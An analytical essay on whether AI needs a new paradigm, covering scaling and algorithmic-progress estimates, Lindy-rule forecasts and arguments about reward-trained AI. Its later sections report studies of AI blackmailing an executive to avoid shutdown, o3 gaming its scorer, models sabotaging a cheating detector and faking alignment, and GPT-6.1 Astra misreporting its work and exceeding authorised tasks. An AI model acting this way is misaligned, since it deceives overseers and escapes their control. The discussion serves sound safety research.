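Diffusion language models learn by filling in tokens hidden at random. To write, they start with only blanks and fill in many at a time. Nie and colleagues found in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2024) that diffusion models needed about 16 times as much compute as ordinary language models to reach the same loss. But Prabhudesai and colleagues showed in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) that they outperform ordinary models when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. Ordinary models gain little from a text after about four readings, while diffusion models kept learning from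 it for around a hundred, because different tokens are hidden each time. If developers run out of fresh text, diffusion models could therefore overtake ordinary ones.

Apart from diffusion, these designs perform similarly. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes made to the transformer after 2017 and found that these hardly affected how steeply it improves with compute, which suggests that architecture matters little. But all these models learn to predict the same human text by gradient descent and stop learning before anyone uses them, so they may share a bottleneck, as one of Byrnes's readers suggested.

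The LSTM's large disadvantage shows that architecture can matter a great deal. Perhaps the transformer removed the main architectural obstacle, and the text or the training signal now limits all the newer designs. The published results are also skewed, because researchers mostly publish new designs that at least match the transformer. One could test whether the text or the training signal is the limit by training the same architectures in a different way, for example with months of reinforcement learning or with updates during use. If they still performed about equally well, architecture would probably matter little. So far, their near parity is good evidence that replacing the transformer with another text predictor won't produce powerful AI by itself, but it is hardly any evidence about paradigms that learn from a different signal.

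### How much progress depends on scale

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a combined score from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's literature review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, finds estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year once their margins of error are included.

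| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | Not given as a yearly range |
| Epoch AI author's best guess, including training after pretraining | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Gundlach and colleagues argue that better methods have helped large developers more than small ones, a difference that a single yearly rate of progress doesn't show. They estimate that a 2023-sized training run needed 3,360 times less compute than it would have with the methods of 2012. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and a better balance between model size and data for another 3.7, and both gains grow with scale. All the other improvements they counted add a combined factor of only 2.6 at that size. In very small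 training runs, the total gain was less than a hundredfold.

Their LSTMs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so applying the results to runs of about 10²² means extending the curves by a factor of 100,000. Over that range, small changes to the slope matter a great deal. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a total of 6,930 for the same period, twice the figure in the current version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Epoch AI also points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

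*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers found algorithms that do well at large scale because they were scaling up. If compute stopped growing, they might find more algorithms that do well at small scale.

The main problem for a new paradigm is that its advantage may not show in the experiments its inventors can afford. At the smallest scales, a transformer was only a few times as efficient as an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues think some methods could do worse than their rivals in small tests but better in large ones. A small lab can partly get around this by training models of several sizes and comparing how quickly each method improves with scale, but confirming that the trend continues at larger scales takes the kind of budget that mostly goes to the current paradigm.

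## How likely is a new paradigm, and how soon?

In the essay with his evolutionary tree of AI, Scott Alexander argues that powerful AI isn't necessarily far away even if language models will never be enough. People who doubt language models often conclude that it must be, because somebody first has to invent something better. Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AI needs a new paradigm, and asks how long we should expect to wait for one.

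Astral Codex Ten bases its estimate on Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it has so far. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the post expects the next idea of that importance in nine years, with a 25% chance within three. Modern deep learning dates from 2010, so the post expects the next idea on that scale in 16 years, with a 25% chance within about five.

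### Deriving the rule

Suppose the last advance of a given size came *a* years ago, and the whole gap between it and the next one lasts *T* years. Someone who knows nothing else could be anywhere in that gap, so the fraction that has already passed, *a*/*T*, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within *t* years if *T* is at most *a* + *t*, which means that this fraction is at least *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of that is

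*P*(within *t* years) = 1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*) = *t*/(*t* + *a*)

This is one half when *t* = *a*, so the median wait is *a*. It is one quarter when *t* = *a*/3, which is 3 years for the transformer and 5.3 years for deep learning. The formula also gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 9*a*, which is 81 years for the transformer.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains the intuition with geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, arriving in the hour before the next eruption would be a remarkable coincidence. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is likely, and the formula puts the chance at 60/(60 + 10), or 86%.

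The derivation has a flaw, however. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, examines the same formula in the version made famous by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. It is true that we are equally likely to be at any point in a gap as long as we don't know how much time has passed. Once we do know, the answer depends on what we already believed about the length of such gaps. If *S*(*T*) is the share of gaps that last longer than *T* years, the correct chance is

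1 − *S*(*a* + *t*)/*S*(*a*)

This equals *t*/(*t* + *a*) for every *a* and *t* only if *S*(*T*) is proportional to 1/*T*. Half as many gaps would then last at least 20 years as last at least 10, and half as many would last at least 2,000 years as last at least 1,000, so gaps would have no typical length.

Dogs do have a typical lifespan. In 1999 Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs over the age of ten that it would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets. Caves concludes that the rule is the best guide only when we can't identify any relevant time scale. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the rule to signals from alien civilisations, cites a more favourable view from the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that many mechanisms produce the Lindy pattern, so it can be useful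 when we know little about lifespans.

AI research lies somewhere in between. Nobody knows the typical interval between paradigms, but we know that the number of researchers is growing fast, that new chips take two or three years to develop, and that spending can't multiply forever. The Lindy estimate is therefore a reasonable starting point, but we should revise it as we get better information.

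### Which advance to count from

The choice of past advance matters more than the formula. The table applies the rule to the landmarks on Alexander's tree, counting from 2026.

| Last advance of the same size | Years ago | 25% chance within | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 71% | 83% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 1.3 years | 56% | 71% |
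| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 36% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 24% | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 8% | 14% |

Yann LeCun thinks the field went wrong with language models, so on his view powerful AI needs an advance about as big as the transformer. Steven Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to use a very different learning algorithm from today's deep learning, which arguably puts him in the last row. Alexander's argument therefore works better against people who share LeCun's doubts than against those who think the whole field has been on the wrong track since the 1960s.

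The list of landmarks is also a matter of judgement. It has nothing between 1967 and 2010, although backpropagation, which made it practical to train networks of several layers, became popular in 1986. Counting from 1986 would raise the ten-year chance from 14% to 20%. Recent steps may look like landmarks only because they are recent. A landmark can also go unrecognised for years, so the next one may already have been published.

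Alexander considers the possibility that the easy discoveries are gone. He replies that a growing field adds researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has added them at an unprecedented rate. He therefore treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. Measuring the gap in work instead of years shows how much this growth could matter. If research effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and continues to do so, the field would take 2.7 years to do as much work as it has done since the transformer, and that would be the new median wait. But this assumes that the next idea takes no more work than the last, which would be false if the easy discoveries are gone.

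A bigger problem is that the formula gives the chance of an advance as big as the transformer, which need not lead to powerful AI. Suppose that only one in three such advances would be enough, and that developing one into powerful AI takes two years. The advance would have to come within three years to produce powerful AI within five, and the chance of that is 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. A third of that is about 8%, compared with the 36% in the table. So the rule is a good answer to people who are sure that a new paradigm is decades away, but it doesn't show that a new paradigm is likely to produce powerful AI soon.

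### Would someone have found it already?

An argument associated with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is a reason to expect a longer wait for a new paradigm. When a technology could make people very rich, many of them look for it, so sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier are rare. If a far better way to build AI existed, somebody would probably have found it. The argument is stronger when applied to early versions, because someone should have a crude method that already does something useful before anyone has the complete one. Early neural networks, for example, read handwritten digits long before they could recognise everyday objects. Byrnes himself describes existing simulations of the cortex as toy models with no practical applications.

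Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare but gives some examples. Wheels on suitcases could have come much earlier, as could the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has more of its wood where players hit the ball. He also lists Bitcoin and, more tentatively, nuclear chain reactions. Another example is causal inference, which confused statisticians for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

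Most of these are weak analogies. Nobody was spending billions of dollars to improve suitcases. Physicists achieved a chain reaction in 1942, only four years after the discovery of fission, so that idea didn't go unused for long. Bitcoin is a better example, since it combined techniques that had mostly existed for a decade, but few people were trying to build such a system. Pearl's framework is the closest match, because many able people had worked on the problem and the solution turned out to be simple.

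Byrnes also cited the Riemann Hypothesis, which had gone unproven despite a million-dollar prize, and argued that its proof might still turn out to be short and elegant. If the proof announced in 2026 holds up, it counts slightly against his argument, because even the shortened version is far too long to be elegant. A shorter proof could still exist, but the long one was found first.

Byrnes's best argument is that the brain exists, which shows that some physical system can learn to run a company from a human lifetime of experience. But this doesn't show that the method is simple enough for people to discover soon, and neuroscientists have been looking for it for a long time. One of Byrnes's readers made that point and drew the hopeful conclusion that anyone who thinks language models will fail no longer has the main reason for expecting powerful AI soon.

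Another reader answered that experiments on the scale of a human lifetime have only just become affordable. At this reader's estimated prices, a laboratory with $10 million could afford about 50 such training runs now and more than 300 in five years. If finding the missing idea depends on trial and error at that scale, past failure is weak evidence about the next decade. Still, the reader didn't think such reasons alone justify more than about a 25% chance within ten years. The Lindy rule gives that figure if the last comparable advance came 30 years ago, between the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning.

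### How doubt about language models changes a forecast

Both readers can be partly right. Take someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of powerful AI within five years if language models are enough, and a 25% chance if they aren't. If she is 60% confident that they are enough, her overall estimate is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 25% = 52%

If her confidence falls to 20%, the estimate drops to 34%. Her doubts should lengthen her timeline, but they don't justify ignoring the next five years. But if she also gave the new-paradigm route a 5% chance, the estimate would fall to 18%. The estimate depends heavily on the chance given to that route, which people who argue about language models seldom state.

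If scaling stops working, Astral Codex Ten predicts only a few months of confusion while the laboratories try the alternatives they already have. That is plausible as long as the laboratories keep their money and chips. If investors lost confidence when language models stalled, the search for a successor could slow when it was most valuable.

### Could today's AI find its successor?

Language models might invent the next paradigm even if they can't become powerful AI themselves. AI companies say AI already plays a large role in their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

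In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

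Neither measure shows whether the AI can choose a good research direction. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers went about as well. Two projects are a very small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of other people's work on their own question. But the result fits METR's finding that models still struggle to design useful AI evaluations. Finding a new paradigm probably requires this kind of judgement more than fast coding.

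Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, like programming libraries or search engines. He doubts that they can build new concepts on top of other new concepts for long, because their weights don't change as they work. A reader suggested that a million copies of one model could each gather a week of experience, which developers could then use to train the next model. Byrnes replied that the next model would also learn the copies' mistakes, which would lead to more mistakes in the next round. Experiments could filter out many of these mistakes, since a training run shows whether a new algorithm works. That gives AI research an advantage over fields such as philosophy, although a promising paradigm may fail many experiments before it succeeds.

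Even without a new paradigm, AI research could accelerate if better AI produced better algorithms, which produced better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works out when this would sustain itself without any additional people or chips. Let *A* be the efficiency of the algorithms, *C* the ability of the AI, and *Ȧ* the speed at which the algorithms improve. An elasticity ε is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

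ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1

The first term covers the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, and is usually well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The second covers their indirect effect through better AI. Suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises AI ability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in ability speeds up research by 0.8%. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so progress would gradually slow without more people or chips. If a 1% gain in ability sped up research by 1.6% instead, the total would be 1.2 and progress would speed up.

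In the calibrated version of the model, each additional point on Epoch's capabilities index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the figure has been roughly estimated at about 9%, although it seems to be rising. The estimate is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which can be wrong. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

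In the model, AI can also become very good at optimising particular things without helping with other kinds of algorithmic improvement. For instance, current AI could keep cutting the cost of training transformers without ever proposing a replacement for them. That would strengthen the current paradigm's lead.

### Sudden or gradual?

When someone finds a better method, the chips needed to scale it up will already exist. The larger model in the original transformer paper took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to train in 2017. GPT-4, released almost six years later, took a million times as many. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each running at 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, could now do GPT-4's training computation in about six days. Alexander points out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which a new paradigm could skip.

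A sensible laboratory would probably make that jump in stages, fixing what broke at each one, because a failed run at full size wastes a great deal of money. Six tenfold steps of two months each would take a year. That is much faster than the transformer's rise, but outsiders would have some warning if the laboratory published its results. A method that needs new kinds of data or doesn't run well on existing chips would take longer.

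Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in anywhere from no time at all to two years. He compares it to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to become far better. A language model gets much of its human-level ability from imitation, so it can be useful long before it could surpass people. Without imitation, a system might become useful and superhuman at almost the same time, in an extreme case within a single training run.

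Those who expect a gradual arrival reply that anything easy to improve will already have been improved by the time AI reaches human level. Byrnes answers that there must then be a bottleneck that is hard to improve, and he can't see what it would be. It would have to allow the new AI to do impressive work but keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of research. Experience in the world could be such a bottleneck. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself and learn the exact result of each, whereas an AI learning to run companies has to wait to see how customers respond. Mathematics and programming involve almost no such delay, so a new paradigm could arrive suddenly in some fields and gradually in others.

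An AI that improves its successors could shorten the transition further, but there are limits here too. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on the generation time, which is how long it takes one AI to produce the next. If that time stays fixed, ability can't shoot up to infinity within a finite period, however large each improvement is. Say the first generation takes six months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. The total then adds up to

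6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months

for infinitely many generations. But if no generation can take less than one month, the shortening stops after about eight generations and 25 months, and from then on there is one new generation a month. Progress could still be extremely fast. Ord shows that growth can outpace any exponential without ever reaching such a vertical limit, and warns that larger jumps between releases would leave society less chance to learn from AI of intermediate power.

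Generation time includes the time spent on training runs. Byrnes expects runs of a couple of weeks for brain-like AGI, so if he is right, his paradigm would leave the most room for this kind of acceleration. For methods that learn from robots or from long business projects, collecting the experience could make the minimum generation time much longer.

### What forecasts assume about a new paradigm

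Byrnes complains that many researchers agree that AI methods could change before superintelligence, then answer every other question as if they won't. Forecasts that extend a trend in time horizons or benchmark scores can avoid this criticism because the trend already includes past changes, such as the arrival of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Extending it assumes only that developers will keep finding new methods at about the same rate. Astral Codex Ten goes further and expects a new paradigm to start where language models stop and to continue at the same speed. That would be a coincidence if ability depended on compute very differently under the new method.

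Trends can last longer than sceptics expect. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalls that a team from Wharton business school fitted levelling-off curves to METR's time horizons in early 2026, shortly before a new model far exceeded their projection. He dates the scaling era from 2019 and uses the Lindy rule to estimate a 2/(2 + 7), or 22%, chance that the trend ends within two years. He recommends this method only to people who don't trust any detailed model of AI progress.

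The shortest forecasts come from inside the industry and mostly assume that the current paradigm can automate research. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. As of July, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. That forecast covers systems built by any method, so forecasters have to allow for a paradigm change, but they don't state how likely they think one is.

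The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date. Its median expert sees an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and puts its arrival at 2050 if that happens. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. A date as late as 2050 leaves time for several new paradigms, unlike Clark's date, which leaves hardly any time.

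Byrnes tends to say that his own paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years" away. The geometric mean of that range is about 11 years, which is also the Lindy median if the last comparable advance came in 2015. So he expects a much deeper break with today's methods than LeCun does, but not a much longer wait.

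## Is AI that learned by imitation safer than AI that learned by reward?

Steven Byrnes expects his paradigm, brain-like AGI, to be much more dangerous than today's language models. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he finds it implausible that today's models are only pretending to be nice while they scheme. But if a future brain-like AGI seemed nice, he would be almost certain it was pretending, unless somebody had first invented a new safety technique. He thinks the two differ because their abilities come from different sources.

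### The argument, step by step

Byrnes restated his case in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Together, the two essays make an argument with five steps:

1. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds good ones. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI does what people do in similar situations, or it looks for whatever actions bring about a certain result.
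2. Pretraining produces the first kind of AI. The model needs no wish to imitate anyone, because training turns what people wrote directly into what it writes.
3. Most people follow norms even when they could gain by breaking them, and the model picks up this habit along with their abilities. Kindness in human writing seldom turns out to be the first stage of a plot, so a model that copies it will mostly stay kind when its situation changes.
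4. An agent that learns from reward alone finds out a great deal about people without taking on their motives. To such an agent, people are facts about the world that it can use, like the weather or a machine.
5. The more of an AI's ability comes from reward, the less human norms protect us from it.

Byrnes illustrates the fourth step with a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. An onlooker learns that people in this queue get ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds. That gives the onlooker a reason to join only if they already want ice cream. Most onlookers would also react to Ahmed himself, perhaps by feeling sorry for him if he looked sad. Byrnes attributes such reactions to our social instincts, which an AI would lack unless its programmers wrote something similar into its reward function.

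He makes the same objection to Yann LeCun's planners and to the agents David Silver and Richard Sutton propose. A good enough planner with the objective "the person is happy" might find that forcibly drugging the person scores best. Punishing an agent for lying is also unreliable, because the punishment comes only when somebody notices the lie, so the agent could learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning not to lie.

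Byrnes thinks humans also learn from reward, and not all humans are ruthless, so learning from reward doesn't have to produce ruthlessness. He claims that it does so by default.

### How much of the ability comes from imitation?

To show how much today's models owe to imitation, Byrnes imagines asking one for a difficult mathematical proof and guesses how likely it is to produce a correct one after each stage of training. One can convert his guesses into bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability:

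bits = log₂(probability after ÷ probability before)

| Stage | Before | After | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| Training on human or AI feedback | 0.1% | 1% | 3.3 |
| RLVR | 1% | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. Byrnes concludes that later training mostly favours some of the model's existing behaviours over others. He adds that this could change if developers scale up RLVR enough, and that we should then worry more.

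The 95% figure depends heavily on the starting point. If we start from a model that picks at random from 100,000 tokens, it has a 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ chance of writing a particular 1,000-token proof, and pretraining supplies more than 99.9% of the bits. Most of these bits go towards spelling, grammar and knowing what a proof looks like. RL can also contribute far more than five bits. In the earlier example of a 20-step proof, it raised the chance of finding each step from 10% to 90%, which comes to 63 bits over the 20 steps.

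A more serious problem is that bits don't measure a model's motives, only where its abilities came from. Suppose that when a pretrained model can't solve a programming task, it admits this 99% of the time and fakes the test results 1% of the time. If RL raises the rate of faking to 90%, it has added only log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits. By Byrnes's measure, nearly all the model's ability would still come from imitation, even though the model would now cheat on most of the tasks it couldn't solve.

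How hard the training pushes matters more. When developers train on human feedback, they usually maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, π is the model being trained, and KL measures how far apart their probabilities are. The best π multiplies the old probability of each answer by *e*^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the faked result earns a reward of 1 and the honest answer earns 0, the rate of faking rises from 1% to about 7% with β = 0.5, and to 99.6% with β = 0.1.

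Byrnes describes feedback training as a "gentle thumb on the scale", which corresponds to a strong penalty (a large β). Developers using RLVR often make this penalty very small or drop it. Byrnes argues that brain-like AGI couldn't have a strong penalty, since it would have to learn its behaviour from scratch through reward.

He also explains why training on human feedback could fail to remove treachery. Suppose a pretrained model is sincerely friendly in 60% of cases, friendly only until it gets a chance to betray someone in 3%, and rude or incoherent in the other 37%. Raters can't distinguish the first two kinds, so their feedback removes only the third. The model now seems friendly all the time, but the ratio of sincere to treacherous behaviour is still 20 to 1. RLVR rewards success by any means, which Byrnes expects to favour the treacherous kind. If each round of RLVR doubled the odds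 of treachery, five rounds would raise its share from 5% to 62%. These numbers are made up, and Byrnes doesn't know how fast the ratio changes or whether careful training could keep it constant.

### The earlier case for language agents

In 2023, before RLVR became common, some researchers argued that language models offered a safer route to AGI. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made this case for language agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model and store their goals, beliefs and plans as text. One of their examples is a simulated town of such agents, where a resident whose written goal was to run in the local election spent his day asking neighbours for their votes.

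They started from an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, who had multiplied four probabilities to get the risk that people lose control of AGI with catastrophic results:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

The first factor is the chance that safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI that performs about as well. The second is the chance that some systems meet situations in which they seek power, and the third is the chance that they gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The fourth is the chance that this would count as an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought language agents should lower the total about tenfold, mostly by reducing the first and third factors. For example, lowering the first three factors to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 would bring the total to just under 1%.

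One of their reasons is that programmers often fail to express what they want as a formula. In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot flipped the red brick over instead. A language agent can simply have "stack the red brick on the blue one" as its goal.

Another reason is that agents can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect apples in a game full of monsters, where shields protected it from attack. When they moved it to a game without monsters, it went on collecting shields. An agent that stores its goal and its plan separately, in words, should be able to tell that shields were only a means. (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also counted readable reasoning as a benefit.)

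Others who favoured language models pointed out that predicting human text puts little pressure on a model to surpass people or make plans of its own. They also warned against training models on tasks that require planning and reward long-term results, which developers have since done. The agents of 2026 still keep their goals as text, but RL has shaped the model that reads the text and decides what to do. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had written assignments and recognised that they were going beyond them.

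The shield example is also some evidence against Byrnes's view, because an agent that learned purely from reward kept collecting shields after they had stopped increasing its reward. If cooperating with people earns reward in 95% of situations, an agent might cooperate in the other 5% out of habit. Byrnes thinks this is a misconception that comes from our own social instincts. His better answer is that agents that never stop learning would soon discover that cooperation earns no reward in those 5% of situations, just as the apple collector would eventually learn to ignore shields. Continued learning would correct many harmful habits too, but it couldn't undo an irreversible act, such as an agent copying itself to computers outside its owner's control.

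### What reward has done to language models

Part of the argument can now be checked, because developers have used RLVR to add more and more reward training to models that began with imitation. In June 2025 METR reported how often OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cheated during its evaluations. On a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in 39 of 128 runs, or 30%. In one run, where it was supposed to make a program faster, it found and returned the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated, and disabled part of the timing. On a broader set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs. METR thought the gap arose partly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. When METR described such behaviour to o3 and asked ten times whether it fitted the user's intentions, o3 answered no every time, so it wasn't simply misunderstanding the request.

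Developers can reduce this kind of cheating. Anthropic said its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and a reader of *Foom & Doom 2* cited the improvement as evidence against Byrnes. Byrnes replied that visible cheating is an ordinary fault that companies can find and fix. He fears a model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape control, when it would be too late to retrain it. The two problems are different, but this distinction also means that no amount of good behaviour in today's models could count as evidence against his view.

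*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, then examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by RL on real exercises from Claude's training that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When they asked it to help build a detector for cheating, it sabotaged the code in 12% of attempts. When they asked about its goals, in half of the cases its private reasoning showed it pretending to share its developers' aims. Ordinary feedback training then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

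These results fit Byrnes's account closely. Reward for success made the model worse, and feedback from raters hid some of the damage. But MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. It still cheated and was rewarded for it in the same way, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. If reward for ruthless success were enough to make a model ruthless, a sentence of permission shouldn't have made so much difference. A likelier explanation is that imitation and reward caused the damage together. The model had probably learned from human text that people who cheat against the rules tend to be dishonest in other ways, and it came to act like such a person when it was rewarded for cheating. Cheating with permission would not imply the same dishonesty.

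### Harm that starts with imitation

Bad behaviour can also spread in this way without any reward. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without mentioning them. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o almost never did. In a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same code, but the user had asked for insecure examples for a class. That model's answers stayed normal, so the harmful answers depended on what writing the code implied about the assistant's character.

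In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a possible mechanism. Certain patterns in a model's internal vectors became stronger after this sort of training, and the most important one was also strongly active on the words of morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. The researchers also produced emergent misalignment with RL, by rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers.

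Human writing therefore contains many bad characters that a model could imitate, and some of them are AIs. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) tested whether stories and articles about dangerous AI can make models dangerous. The study trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text with different amounts of discussion about how AI behaves. Adding documents about misbehaving AI increased misbehaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Some of the difference remained after further training. The models were small and only answered questions about what they would do, which is easier than doing it, but the experiment isolates the effect of pretraining better than any test of a commercial chatbot could.

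The most widely reported test of commercial models is harder to interpret. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so this behaviour doesn't seem to depend on heavy RLVR. The scenario resembles the plot of a thriller, and the researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down. A model might blackmail the executive to keep itself running or because such stories usually continue that way, but the harm to him would be the same.

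A model learns many possible characters from human text, and later training by either imitation or reward can bring out a bad one. Byrnes acknowledges some of this when he mentions the threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made in 2023. The evidence rules out the simple view that pretraining makes a model kind and RL undoes that, but it doesn't show that imitation is as dangerous as reward. Byrnes may still be right that human text favours kind behaviour over treachery. If so, a paradigm without human text would lose that advantage along with the bad characters.

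### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

More recently, OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In some of OpenAI's own tests, the model did not accurately report what it had done, and it behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user first.

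Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was also less prone to "model laziness" (stopping before a task is complete). But when it met an obstacle, it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even where that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permissions.

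This resembles the trade-off Byrnes expects, in which developers make models more competent but worse behaved. Rewarding finished tasks would favour persistence, and a persistent agent has more reason to ignore a limit that blocks it. But OpenAI had not yet established the cause when it cancelled the launch. The accounts include no failure rates and no description of how OpenAI changed the training, so we can't tell whether additional RL was responsible. The tests caught the problem before release, as a company would hope with visible faults, but we can't tell from them how many faults a more careful model would have hidden.

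### Does this evidence apply to other paradigms?

All these findings come from systems that began by imitating people. Thane Ruthenis argued in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) that we can learn very little from such systems about the AI that people have traditionally feared, which models the world, pursues its own goals and can plot in secret. He agreed with the optimists that language models weren't like that, but he took this as a sign that they weren't on the way to AGI. He compared studying them with studying gorillas' brains to learn how to win a philosophical debate against a human.

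Ruthenis thinks language models are safe for the same reason that they are limited, so anyone who removes the limit also removes the safety. He imagines a researcher who correctly concludes that today's models can't scheme. Years later the researcher fixes a flaw in the architecture, still believing that "AI is safe", and doesn't realise that the old conclusion depended on the flaw.

Byrnes sees a similar dilemma. Either language models continue to depend on imitation and never get far beyond human knowledge, or developers find a way to take them further and lose the protection that imitation gave. He imagines millions of language models in a sealed box for thousands of years, with a simulated world to explore but no new data from people. To build new sciences as humanity did, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks they would have to select ideas by how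 well they work, and that after enough centuries this selection would outweigh everything they had learned from human text.

A reader asked Byrnes why a model couldn't also imitate how humans make discoveries, including the social instincts that keep people from being ruthless as they do so. Byrnes answered that models are good at imitating a person before and after a month of studying a new subject, but not the learning in between. If a future model could learn the whole process from examples, his dilemma would be much weaker.

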